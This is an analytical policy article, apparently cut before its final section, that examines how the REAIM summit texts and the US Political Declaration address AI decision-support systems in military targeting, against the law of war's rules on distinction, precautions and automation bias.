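# AI decision support in military targeting: what the REAIM summits and the US Political Declaration say

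## How AI supports targeting decisions, and what the law of war already required

Between February 2023 and February 2026, groups of states endorsed four non-binding texts on the military use of artificial intelligence. Three came out of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM): the Call to Action (The Hague, February 2023), the Blueprint for Action (Seoul, September 2024) and the Pathways to Action (A Coruña, Spain, February 2026). The fourth is the November 2023 version of the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Critics object that none of the four specifies how certain an attacker should be when the choice of target is based on a statistical output, such as a score for how likely someone is to belong to an armed group. Whether the objection is fair depends on the wording of the texts, how the software works,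 and what the law of war already required before the summits.

A decision-support system is software that gives information, predictions or recommendations to the person making a decision. Older systems ran on rules that programmers wrote by hand. Current interest comes from versions that use machine learning and language models to combine many sources of data. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish three functions: describing a situation, predicting how it will develop, and recommending an action. One system may do any or all of these.

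They also condense several published military doctrines into a four-phase targeting cycle. Suppose an army suspects that a man belongs to an armed group.

- **Setting objectives.** Commanders decide what the campaign should achieve, for instance weakening the group's rocket units. Nobody has the man in view yet. Blanchard and Bruun think serious AI support at this level is still more aspiration than fact, though software for wargaming may shape the goals indirectly.
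- **Developing targets.** Analysts build a list, and here the man first appears. Software can describe, by pulling his calls and movements out of a mass of intelligence. It can recommend, by nominating him because his daily habits resemble those of other suspects. It can also predict how many civilians a strike on his house would harm. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps choose the munition.
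- **Executing the mission.** Software can track him and suggest which available weapon suits the attack. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses phone location data to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place.
- **Assessing the result.** Software can help estimate the damage and draft the report, which may send analysts back to the list. The phases overlap in practice and sometimes run at once.

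An autonomous weapon system works only in the execution phase. Once activated, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. If it mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it. A decision-support system can make the same mistake, but harm follows only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. The safeguards therefore differ. Designers of an autonomous weapon can restrict its target types, area and running time, or give an operator a way to switch it off. For decision support, Blanchard and Bruun emphasize users' ability to challenge, correct or disregard the software's output.

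The line between decision support and autonomous weapons is less firm than the definitions suggest. With the same hardware, the American Patriot missile system can run in a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, or in an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages on its own. In some experimental programmes, engineers have connected decision support to fire control, so that the software cues a weapon for the user. Tan (2026) also complains, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

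The line between decision support and autonomous weapons can also blur because of how people use a system, without any change to the system itself. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and time pressure makes it worse. According to press reports, a human operator formally authorises the strikes recommended by Israel's Habsora ("Gospel") system, but the system is meant to produce recommendations rapidly. In the worst case that Blanchard and Bruun describe, the operator passively approves every recommendation, and the decision-support system becomes in effect an autonomous weapon. To judge how much control the operator has, one therefore needs to know how long they have to decide, what other information they can check, and whether they ever refuse.

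### From data to a nomination

Software usually cannot observe the fact that makes someone a lawful target. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls such a fact a "legally determinative feature" and gives the example of carrying munitions for an armed group. The software relies mostly on proxy features, which tend to accompany that fact but do not themselves make someone a lawful target. A uniform is also a proxy, and an excellent one in a conventional war between states. Members of armed groups often don't wear uniforms, so developers combine many weak proxies. Media reports about Israeli practice mention sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

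In rough outline, developers give the system records of people whom the army already believes to be members. A learning algorithm finds characteristics that these people share, then looks for the same characteristics across the wider population. For each person, it adds up the evidence for and against membership and returns a number. This number is a probabilistic output but not necessarily a probability. It may only rank people from least to most similar to the presumed members, so an operator who reads 90 as "90 per cent certain" could be badly wrong.

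Someone has to set a threshold score above which the system or its user treats a person as a possible target. The best-known account of such a threshold concerns Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. *+972 Magazine* reported in April 2024 that Lavender rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 and that those above a set level became proposed targets. A human operator then reportedly checked only that the person was male. The facts are disputed, and Wolf uses the report as an illustration without vouching for it.

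If the threshold score for nominating someone as a target is raised, the system wrongly nominates fewer civilians but misses more fighters. The data cannot determine where to set the threshold, because that depends on which mistakes to tolerate and how many. Whoever sets it makes that choice for everyone the system scores, before any operator sees a name.

### The rules on choosing targets

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its main written rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The protocol contains no exception for attacks planned with the help of software.

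The law starts from the principle of distinction. Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, an attacker must presume that they are not being used to contribute to military action. This presumption does not clearly cover objects such as roads or communications masts.

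The two articles deliberately use different wording. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, examined the negotiating records for Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). The drafters replaced "presumed" with "considered" in the rule on persons, partly to avoid confusion with a separate presumption about prisoners of war and partly because several delegations wanted language a soldier could follow. Nasu and Watts infer that the rule on persons is less formal than a courtroom presumption. They also stress that both rules apply only where there is doubt. This condition matters for decision support because an output that looks confident may remove the doubt that would have protected the person.

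Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Before an attack, those who plan or decide on it must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol does not prohibit attacking it. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account, so an army need not take every conceivable precaution. On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible when the civilian harm it prevents outweighs the military disadvantage of taking it.

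Wolf also argues that the duty to verify covers the choice of method and proxies, the setting of the threshold and the later work of finding the right person, as well as the operator's final look at a name, because care at one stage achieves little if carelessness at the next undoes it. He cites the strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war, where the attackers had mistaken the embassy for a different building. His argument implies that an army using a scoring system should establish how often the system wrongly flags civilians, because otherwise it cannot judge whether another check is worthwhile. This is one scholar's interpretation, but it is hard to see how the duty could serve its purpose if it began only after the software had finished.

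Even if the man is a fighter, an attack on him while his family is at home must still be proportionate. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Software can estimate how many people are in the house, but someone still has to judge whether killing them would be excessive.

Article 36 applies much earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Autonomous weapons plainly need this review, but Blanchard and Bruun point out that it is less clear whether decision-support systems do. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that review should cover software built into weapon platforms and software that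 influences how forces use weapons. States have not worked through the question systematically.

None of these articles gives a numerical level of certainty. They use words such as "doubt", "feasible" and "excessive", while a scoring system needs a number before it can nominate anyone as a target. Lawyers disagree about how much doubt is too much, but the treaty clearly requires someone to make that judgment.

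### Whom the rules bind

Additional Protocol I binds the states that have joined it, which numbered 174 in June 2024 (ICRC, 2024). Andorra acceded a year later, according to the Dutch government's treaty list, Overheid.nl's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Several states with large or active armed forces have not joined. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified the protocol, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed it, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*.

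Outsiders are still subject to customary international law, which comes from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. The duty to verify is probably customary in both wars between states and civil wars. It is less clear that the presumption of civilian status is customary. Nasu and Watts call the question unsettled and observe that the ICRC's study of customary law does not list the presumption as a rule, although its commentary offers some support.

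Ryan Goodman's *Clear Error in the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, published in Just Security, shows that the US delegation negotiating the Protocol supported a presumption of civilian status for persons but objected to one for objects. Yet the first edition of the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, in 2015, denied that customary law contained such a presumption for either. It said a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to hide among civilians.

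The Department reversed its position in July 2023. Under the revised manual, commanders must presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the Department's general counsel, called this a "legal duty" in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, but noted that the manual does not necessarily reflect the views of the whole US government.

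The new text sets a firm presumption but a flexible standard for overcoming it. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, explains that a commander needs an honest and genuine belief that the target is a military objective, but that there is no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". What is reasonable depends on the time available, the danger to civilians if the decision is wrong, the danger to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. Commanders who act in good faith and take feasible precautions may attack "even if they have some doubt". Speculation is not enough. For example, the manual says that being a male of military age, with nothing more, does not make someone a target. A high score from an AI system would be additional information, but the manual leaves its weight to professional judgment.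 The manual's list of precautions includes reviewing the accuracy and reliability of the information behind an assessment.

The 2023 revision also refers to practices, such as those in the Pentagon's 2022 civilian-harm plan, for countering the cognitive biases that lead soldiers to misidentify targets. Rose and Allam (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon had since gutted the programme that grew out of that plan, though they thought it might be partly restored (*Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*).

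The United Kingdom is a party to the Protocol, but when it ratified in January 1998 it declared its own understanding of Article 50, reproduced in *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998). In the British view, the rule on doubt applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the information reasonably available from all sources, and it does not override the commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve his military situation. The American presumption, by contrast, applies even without doubt, and Nasu and Watts complain that it goes further than parties to the Protocol have accepted. The two countries are close on the narrower question of whether a commander may attack with some doubt remaining, though neither has put a figure on how much.

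### What a non-binding text can change

The rules on precautions are "obligatory standards of conduct", as Queguiner puts it in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, and a state that violates them incurs international responsibility. A state that endorses a political declaration takes on no new legal duty, and if it later ignores the text, other governments can complain but cannot cite a breach of law. Because such a declaration is not binding, states also cannot use it to amend the Protocol or excuse themselves from customary law. An army whose government has endorsed a vague line about human judgment must still comply fully with Article 57.

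Nonbinding texts can still change what armies do. Governments can write them into doctrine, training and purchasing requirements, and can agree on them without waiting for legislatures to ratify them. States outside the Protocol can join on the same terms as its parties, which is useful because the United States is outside it. Over time a text may also become part of the evidence for how states interpret a loose word such as "feasible", particularly if they act on the text and say that the law requires them to, though a document that disclaims legal force is weak evidence by itself. States could agree, for example, that no one goes onto a target list because of a score alone, or that whoever sets a threshold must first see the system's error rates. Courts could not enforce either promise, but each would give a commander a much clearer idea of what verifying a machine's nomination involves.

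## 2023: the Hague Call to Action and the US Political Declaration

Two of the four texts began at the first REAIM summit, which the Netherlands and South Korea held in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The summit drew about 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups, according to the Government of the Netherlands. On the second day, government representatives agreed the Call to Action, and the US State Department released a draft of its Political Declaration. Neither document mentions the other. Companies and research institutes could join the Call to Action, but the Declaration is only for states.

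### The Call to Action

The REAIM Call to Action has 25 numbered paragraphs, none of which contains the terms "decision-support system", "international humanitarian law" (IHL), "weapon" or "target". On the law, the endorsers stress only that militaries should use AI "in full accordance with international legal obligations", which include IHL but also every other agreement a state has signed.

A few paragraphs still apply to decision support. In paragraph 6 the endorsers note that AI can "shape and impact decision making" and pledge to work to keep humans "responsible and accountable for decisions". This is a fairly weak safeguard by itself, because an operator who approves a name every few seconds is still formally accountable for each one, even if he hasn't thought about it.

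Paragraph 12 deals more directly with the operator's difficulty. It concerns safeguards and human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". A government could take this as a reason to give operators more time per target, or it could conclude that people will never keep up and that the software should do more of the checking. Paragraph 13 addresses automation bias without naming it. It states that personnel should understand the limitations of AI systems, such as biases in the data, and need training on how far to rely on them.

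*REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023) lists 57 endorsers, including China, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Iraq, Rwanda, Yemen and Palestine. Many reports give a higher figure that goes back to *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* (Hoekstra, 2023), in which the Dutch foreign minister told delegates that "more than 60 countries" had already endorsed. The official list is the safer source. The hosts had not invited Russia. India, Brazil and South Africa attended without endorsing, and Israel, whose targeting software has attracted the most press attention, is not on the list.

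Human rights experts and academics complained that the Hague Call to Action had no legal force and ignored AI-guided drones and the risk of escalation, Reuters reported in the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. In Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, Tobias Vestner and Juliette François-Blouin called it "relatively unspecific regarding concrete measures and prudent in terms of commitment", but saw political value in getting so many states, including China, to address the subject at all.

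Opinio Juris' *'Responsible AI' in the Military Domain* makes the more serious accusation that the phrase "responsible AI" may divert effort from binding rules, because nobody has defined it and each government can decide for itself what counts. The post also reports that Petter Bedoire, chief technology officer of the arms manufacturer Saab, wanted more guidance from governments because "IHL is not precise enough". The Call to Action offered little. It is harder to tell whether the Call harmed the prospects for a treaty, since the UN talks on autonomous weapons had been stuck since 2019, as the post acknowledges.

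### What changed between February and November

The American draft was more specific. But by late October 2023, the United States had not announced any endorsing states, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the draft "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

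Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* sets out the draft's twelve clauses. The November version, available from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan as *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, has ten measures, lettered A to J.

| Subject | February draft | November text |
|---|---|---|
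| Principles | Adopt, publish and implement principles | A: "publish" gone, though endorsers separately promise to release "appropriate information" |
| Law | "Effective steps, such as legal reviews", so that AI "will only be used" lawfully | B: "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews"; "only" gone; new sentence on using AI to protect civilians |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control of all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | No equivalent |
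| Senior oversight | Covers "all" high-consequence military AI | C: "all" gone; oversight to be effective and appropriate |
| Bias | "Deliberate steps" to minimize unintended bias | D: "proactive steps" |
| Care | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | E: "appropriate care" |
| Auditing | Auditable methods, data sources and documentation | F: also transparent, but to a state's own "relevant defense personnel" |
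| Training | Enough understanding for context-informed judgments | G: the same, and also to "mitigate the risk of automation bias" |
| Defined uses | Explicit and well defined | H: no change |
| Testing | Rigorous, over the whole life cycle, with monitoring of self-learning systems | I: nearly the same; monitoring is now one example of a method |
| Safeguards | Design in the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch systems off | J: "appropriate safeguards", with those abilities as examples |
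| Further talks | To include exports of military AI | Now among the closing commitments; exports gone |

Most of the edits loosen the text, but those to the legal language do not. In the preamble to the February version, the U.S. Department of State (2023) presented the clauses as "best practices". Duke University's *The law and the U.S.’ new declaration on military uses of AI* (2023) objected that some of them were already binding law, and quoted the legal scholar Mike Schmitt's worry about what states might conclude from a non-binding label. The November text replaces "best practices" with "measures" and adds a sentence to the preamble affirming that military use of AI "must be in compliance with applicable international law".

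The most important deletion for targeting is "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase never specified a level, so removing it did not remove a clear rule. But it did call for judgment from anyone developing, deploying or using military AI. The final text mentions judgment only in measure G, under which training should enable judgments "on the use of those systems". That wording better describes a commander deciding whether to rely on a system at all than an operator deciding whether a particular man belongs to an armed group.

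The nuclear clause disappeared. A 2024 commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) urged Washington to seek consensus on the missing nuclear norms, which suggests that some governments had objected to them. The United States had not dropped the idea, however. CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* reported in November 2023 that Washington was also asking other nations to agree that humans should remain in control of nuclear weapons.

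*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) gives the fullest explanation of the final text. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the Declaration, but his co-author Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, did not. They comment on every measure but don't explain any of the deletions. The State Department had said in February that it would seek other governments' views, so the deletions probably resulted from bargaining, though which government asked for what is unknown.

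### Whether the Declaration covers decision support

Steene and Jenks explicitly count decision-support systems as "military AI capabilities", along with weapons, payroll software and tools for combining intelligence. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), an article from the Defense Department's news service, contains the same list in almost the same words.

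The Declaration does not use the term "decision support", but its closing paragraph gives "making predictions, or generating recommendations" as examples of what AI does, and adds that an application may "perform tasks that remain purely in the digital realm". This wording clearly covers targeting software without naming it. The drafters seem to have chosen it deliberately, since the February definition, quoted in the *American Journal of International Law* note, ended its list of examples with "taking action" instead of "generating recommendations". An endorsing government would therefore struggle to argue that the Declaration excludes decision support. Still, the explicit statement about decision support comes from the United States, and the other endorsers agreed only to the general wording.

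### The measures applied to a scoring system

If an endorsing state buys software that scores a population for resemblance to known members of an armed group, under measure B it should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to ensure lawful use. Measure B applies to every military AI capability, so the state need not first decide whether the software is a "means or method of warfare", which helps with the uncertainty over Article 36. But a legal review is only one example of an appropriate step. Steene and Jenks also mention law-of-war training and channels for reporting violations, so a state could choose those and skip the review.

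Measure C calls for senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of AI for "high-consequence applications", which must surely include choosing whom to attack. Steene and Jenks point out that C does not cover use, which they assign to B, E and G. Their model is the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which generally requires a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. A senior official might therefore approve the scoring system with a strict threshold. If a commander lowered the threshold three months later because the list of targets was running short, C would not require another senior review.

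That commander would still have to exercise "appropriate care" under measure E. Steene and Jenks rightly take this to include obeying the law of armed conflict, but that law already includes Article 57's "everything feasible" standard, so measure E adds no separate test.

Measure F is more useful because auditors could use it to find out which people's records trained the system and which proxies, such as changing phones, count towards a score. But the auditors would have to come from the state's own defence establishment, and Steene and Jenks confirm that F gives outsiders no access. F also covers only how developers built the system, so it does not require a record of who approved which name, or how quickly.

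Measure H requires explicit, well-defined uses, and Measure I requires rigorous testing within those uses. Under both, an army that had tested its software for sorting intelligence leads would need to test it again before using it to nominate people for attack. Steene and Jenks say testing should become more rigorous as the consequences of failure grow, so targeting would need some of the most rigorous testing. Measure I does not specify what test result would be good enough.

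Measure J is the least suited to decision support. It calls for safeguards against failure, such as deactivating a system that shows "unintended behavior". Steene and Jenks insist that J is not limited to weapons, but their example is the automatic self-destruct on a space rocket, whose failure is obvious. A scoring system that nominates a civilian may be working as its developers intended, because any threshold produces some wrong names, and in that case nobody would see a reason to switch it off.

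### Does training reduce automation bias?

That leaves measure G, which relies on training to stop people from agreeing with a machine "reflexively or thoughtlessly", in Steene and Jenks' words. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the first direct experimental evidence on this from a military population. Lauren Kahn praised the Declaration as "incredibly significant" when it came out.

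Researchers compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile, using the wing taper, wing tips and tail. In most rounds participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still being tested.

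The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer themselves. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of these rounds, and cadets in 3.9 per cent. The totals used for these percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. A model of only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, predicted rates of 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for cadets.

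The two groups made the opposite error, rejecting correct AI advice, at almost the same rate. Kahn and colleagues report that the public did so in 45.1 per cent of rounds and cadets in 44.4 per cent. These figures are probably too high, because the analysis appears to include rounds in which the AI merely confirmed a participant's first answer. It covers 516 cadet rounds, about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. Participants who rightly kept their first answer would then count as having rejected the advice. The result for automation bias is more reliable, because a participant could switch to a wrong answer only after starting with the right one.

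Future officers resisted bad advice better than their civilian peers, but training may not be the reason. Kahn and colleagues did not randomly assign anyone to West Point, and they acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause. The cadets took the survey in 2025 and the public in 2022. Cadets had also identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap in resisting bad advice persisted after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But their index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI did not predict who made the error, which fits poorly with the theory behind measure G that understanding a system protects people from trusting it too much.

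Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not, whereas the public barely reacted to the difference. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets were trusting a label. The same habit would do harm in an army that overstated its test results.

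Advice was also easier to verify in the experiment than it is in targeting. The researchers left the harder rounds out of the main analysis because a hidden feature made it impossible to verify the advice. An operator looking at a man's score is usually in that position, since membership of an armed group has no visible feature like wing shape to check. Operator training also can't correct a bad instruction from above. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures directing soldiers to trust an algorithm more than is warranted could also lead to bad results. They think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to check Lavender's output were probably wrong, and that its use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, training under measure G would need to include the commanders who set the threshold as well as the people working through the list.

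### Endorsements, working groups and the end of American leadership

Support grew quickly after the final text was released. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, and Vergun reported 47 three weeks later. Wang, in *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China*, noted that China, a leading AI power that had endorsed the Call to Action, had not joined. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) put the total at 54 by March 2024, and Kahn and colleagues put it at nearly 60 by that October. The CNAS commentary, which Lawfare first published, cautioned that talking only to governments that already agree does little to change behaviour.

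The endorsers held their first plenary near Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) counted 46 endorsing governments and 14 observers. They met behind closed doors and divided nearly all the measures among three working groups:

- **Assurance**, under the United States and Bahrain, took defined uses, testing and safeguards (H, I and J).
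- **Accountability**, under Canada and Portugal, took care, auditability and training (E, F and G).
- **Oversight**, under Austria, took legal reviews, senior officials and bias (B, C and D).

Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense it was important that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper". The groups were to work for a year and report to a second plenary in 2025.

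The process stopped after Donald Trump returned to office, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (February 2026). In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported, warning of "a global governance regime". The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and accepts "any lawful use". Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes an overall shift from multilateral leadership to a more isolationist position.

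Meanwhile, American use of decision support has grown. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, getting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a presidential memorandum of June 2026 provides that commanders "remain accountable" for meeting legal and constitutional obligations when they adopt AI. This is close to paragraph 6 of the Call to Action, but the memorandum is a domestic order that a president can change alone.

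The endorsements still stand after the end of the meetings, and the other governments can carry out measures A to J without Washington. However, they no longer have the meetings where they were supposed to compare how they do so. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* suggests that middle powers use the REAIM summits to take over some of the Declaration's work on helping states build expertise.

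## 2024 to 2026: decision support is named, and support for the texts falls

The second REAIM summit, held in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, produced the Blueprint for Action, the first of the four texts to name decision-support systems. In paragraph 4, the endorsers recognize that some "possible high impact applications" could deserve particular policy attention (REAIM, 2024). Their examples are AI-enabled weapons, "decision-support systems for combat operations", and AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. The Blueprint sets no rule specific to decision support, but it groups software that nominates people for attack with AI-enabled weapons, which neither of the 2023 texts had done explicitly.

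### The Blueprint's principles

Under paragraph 7, AI applications must comply with international law, including, "as applicable", the UN Charter, IHL and human rights law. The Call to Action had mentioned only legal obligations in general. Naming IHL creates no new duty, but the mention of human rights law could matter, because a scoring system needs surveillance data on a whole population. Blanchard and Bruun think the effect of this surveillance on human rights needs much more study.

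Paragraph 9 lists six principles, (a) to (f). Under the first four, AI should be ethical and "human-centric", its use must comply with national and international law, humans remain responsible for its effects, and safeguards should reduce the risk of malfunctions and bias. None of these four requires a government to give operators more time to review each name.

Principle (e) addresses the operator's work more directly. It says "appropriate human involvement" should continue through development, deployment and use, including measures "that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". The final Political Declaration had dropped the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment ten months earlier. The idea returned in Seoul, and the United States endorsed both texts. But a measure that "relates to" judgment could be a training course rather than a requirement that someone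 examine the evidence. The principle also suits autonomous weapons better than decision support, where a person always formally controls the use of force but may not form their own judgment. The reference to development is more helpful, because it could cover the choice of proxies and threshold.

The most demanding principle is (f), under which relevant personnel should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust" a system's outputs. Suppose the software gives a man a score of 90. To explain the score, an operator would need to know which characteristics raised it, such as frequent changes of phone. To trace it, she would need to go back to the records and check that the phone was his. Both are difficult with a model that combines many weak signals. The endorsers acknowledge this by adding that efforts to improve explainability and traceability "need to continue", but they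 do not specify what an army should do in the meantime. "Trust" also fits poorly with the other verbs, since an operator who traces a score to somebody else's phone should trust it less.

The Blueprint is weaker than the Political Declaration on testing and legal review. In paragraphs 10 and 11, endorsers commit to further discussion of measures such as rigorous testing and "encourage" the development of legal review procedures. Manoj Harjani, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, complained in *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) that the Blueprint had neither guidance on implementation nor an institution to organise it. He added that few countries can review new weapons, and that a general-purpose technology is harder to review than a missile. He suggested working groups, each under one of the five governments then co-hosting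 the process: Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) that 61 states supported the Blueprint and more than 90 sent representatives to the ministerial meeting. China had endorsed the Call to Action but did not endorse the Blueprint. The South Korean announcement does not mention China's decision.

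### The Pathways to Action

Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. The summit's Pathways to Action aims to turn REAIM's earlier principles into practice, and its paragraph 12 is about decision support. The paragraph first emphasises that such systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". This is better than the Blueprint's wording because it covers the judgement itself and not only control over the use of force. An operator's approval of every name within seconds would be hard to reconcile with it.

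The rest of paragraph 12 is more flexible. The nature and degree of human involvement should be "appropriate", given the operational context, the function performed, the system's technical characteristics and capabilities, human factors such as training and fatigue, and the risks and benefits. Most of these factors would favour more scrutiny of a scoring system. Nominating a man for attack is a graver function than sorting intercepted calls. An opaque model needs more checking than a simple one, and an operator at the end of a night shift perhaps shouldn't approve names at all. Operational context can favour less scrutiny, because a commander under attack may have only minutes. The endorsers did not rank the factors, so a government could cite urgency to justify a cursory check.

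The campaign group Human Rights Watch offers a reply in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). It accepts that whether a precaution is feasible depends on the circumstances, but argues that an army that chooses a fast AI-enabled method cannot then use the resulting lack of time as an excuse for not verifying its targets. This seems right for planned attacks, since a strike on a house does not become urgent merely because software found the address quickly. The argument is weaker where the enemy sets the pace, for example when missiles are already in the air.

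Paragraphs 14 to 20 cover what states should do at home. All of them follow the words "we invite all stakeholders", and some of the verbs weaken the request further. Under paragraph 14, states should "consider" assessing legal, humanitarian and operational risks before they deploy a system, and should update the assessment as the system or the battlefield changes. For a scoring system, this would mean reassessing the risks once the armed group changed its habits, because the old proxies might then pick out the wrong people.

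Paragraph 15 promotes robust testing, with certification "where appropriate", and would limit each system to the uses for which it has passed tests. This is close to measures H and I of the Political Declaration. The requirements should be proportionate to the intended benefits and risks, but the paragraph sets no pass mark, so one army could accept an error rate that another would reject.

Paragraph 16 has firmer wording on legal review, under which states should "conduct" reviews of "weapons, means, and methods of warfare enabled by AI". Those are the categories of Article 36, so the paragraph leaves open whether software that only nominates targets needs a review. The Declaration's measure B avoids that gap but makes the review optional.

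The biggest advance for decision support is in paragraph 18, which calls for audit trails and documentation "across the life cycle", along with ways to report incidents. The Declaration's measure F covers only how developers built the system. A full audit trail would show who lowered the threshold, who approved a name and how long the approval took. But paragraph 18 does not list these details, so an army could keep a less detailed log and still consider itself compliant. The paragraph also does not give anyone outside the army access to the records.

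Paragraph 17 of the Pathways calls for protecting data against poisoning, which matters if an armed group learns to corrupt the records used to produce a score. Under paragraphs 19 and 20, states should adopt procedures that ensure accountability, including through doctrine, rules of engagement and interface design, and should encourage clear chains of command. They should also consider digital forensics and processes for investigating attacks. A government could use its rules of engagement to forbid strikes based on a score alone, although the Pathways does not propose this.

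### The Global Commission's recommendations

After the first summit, the Dutch government set up the Global Commission on REAIM to help develop norms, and the commission published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by Harjani and Mei Ching Liu, compares the report's advice with the Pathways and finds that the states generally adopted the commission's three guiding principles but only two of its five core recommendations. Those two recommendations were to anchor military AI in ethics and international law, and to adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life.

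The Pathways left out a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent mechanism for dialogue, and a central network of experts. Harjani and Liu attribute the nuclear omission to the nuclear powers' reluctance to accept conditions on their arsenals. In 2025 every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear risk. The Pathways also dropped the non-binding line on human control of nuclear weapons that endorsers of the Blueprint had accepted in Seoul.

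They attribute the other two omissions to the cost of new institutions. Paragraph 24 partly reflects the idea of an expert network, since it promotes regional centres of excellence and knowledge-sharing hubs. The absence of a permanent dialogue probably matters more for targeting, because the Political Declaration's meetings had already stopped.

### Fewer endorsements

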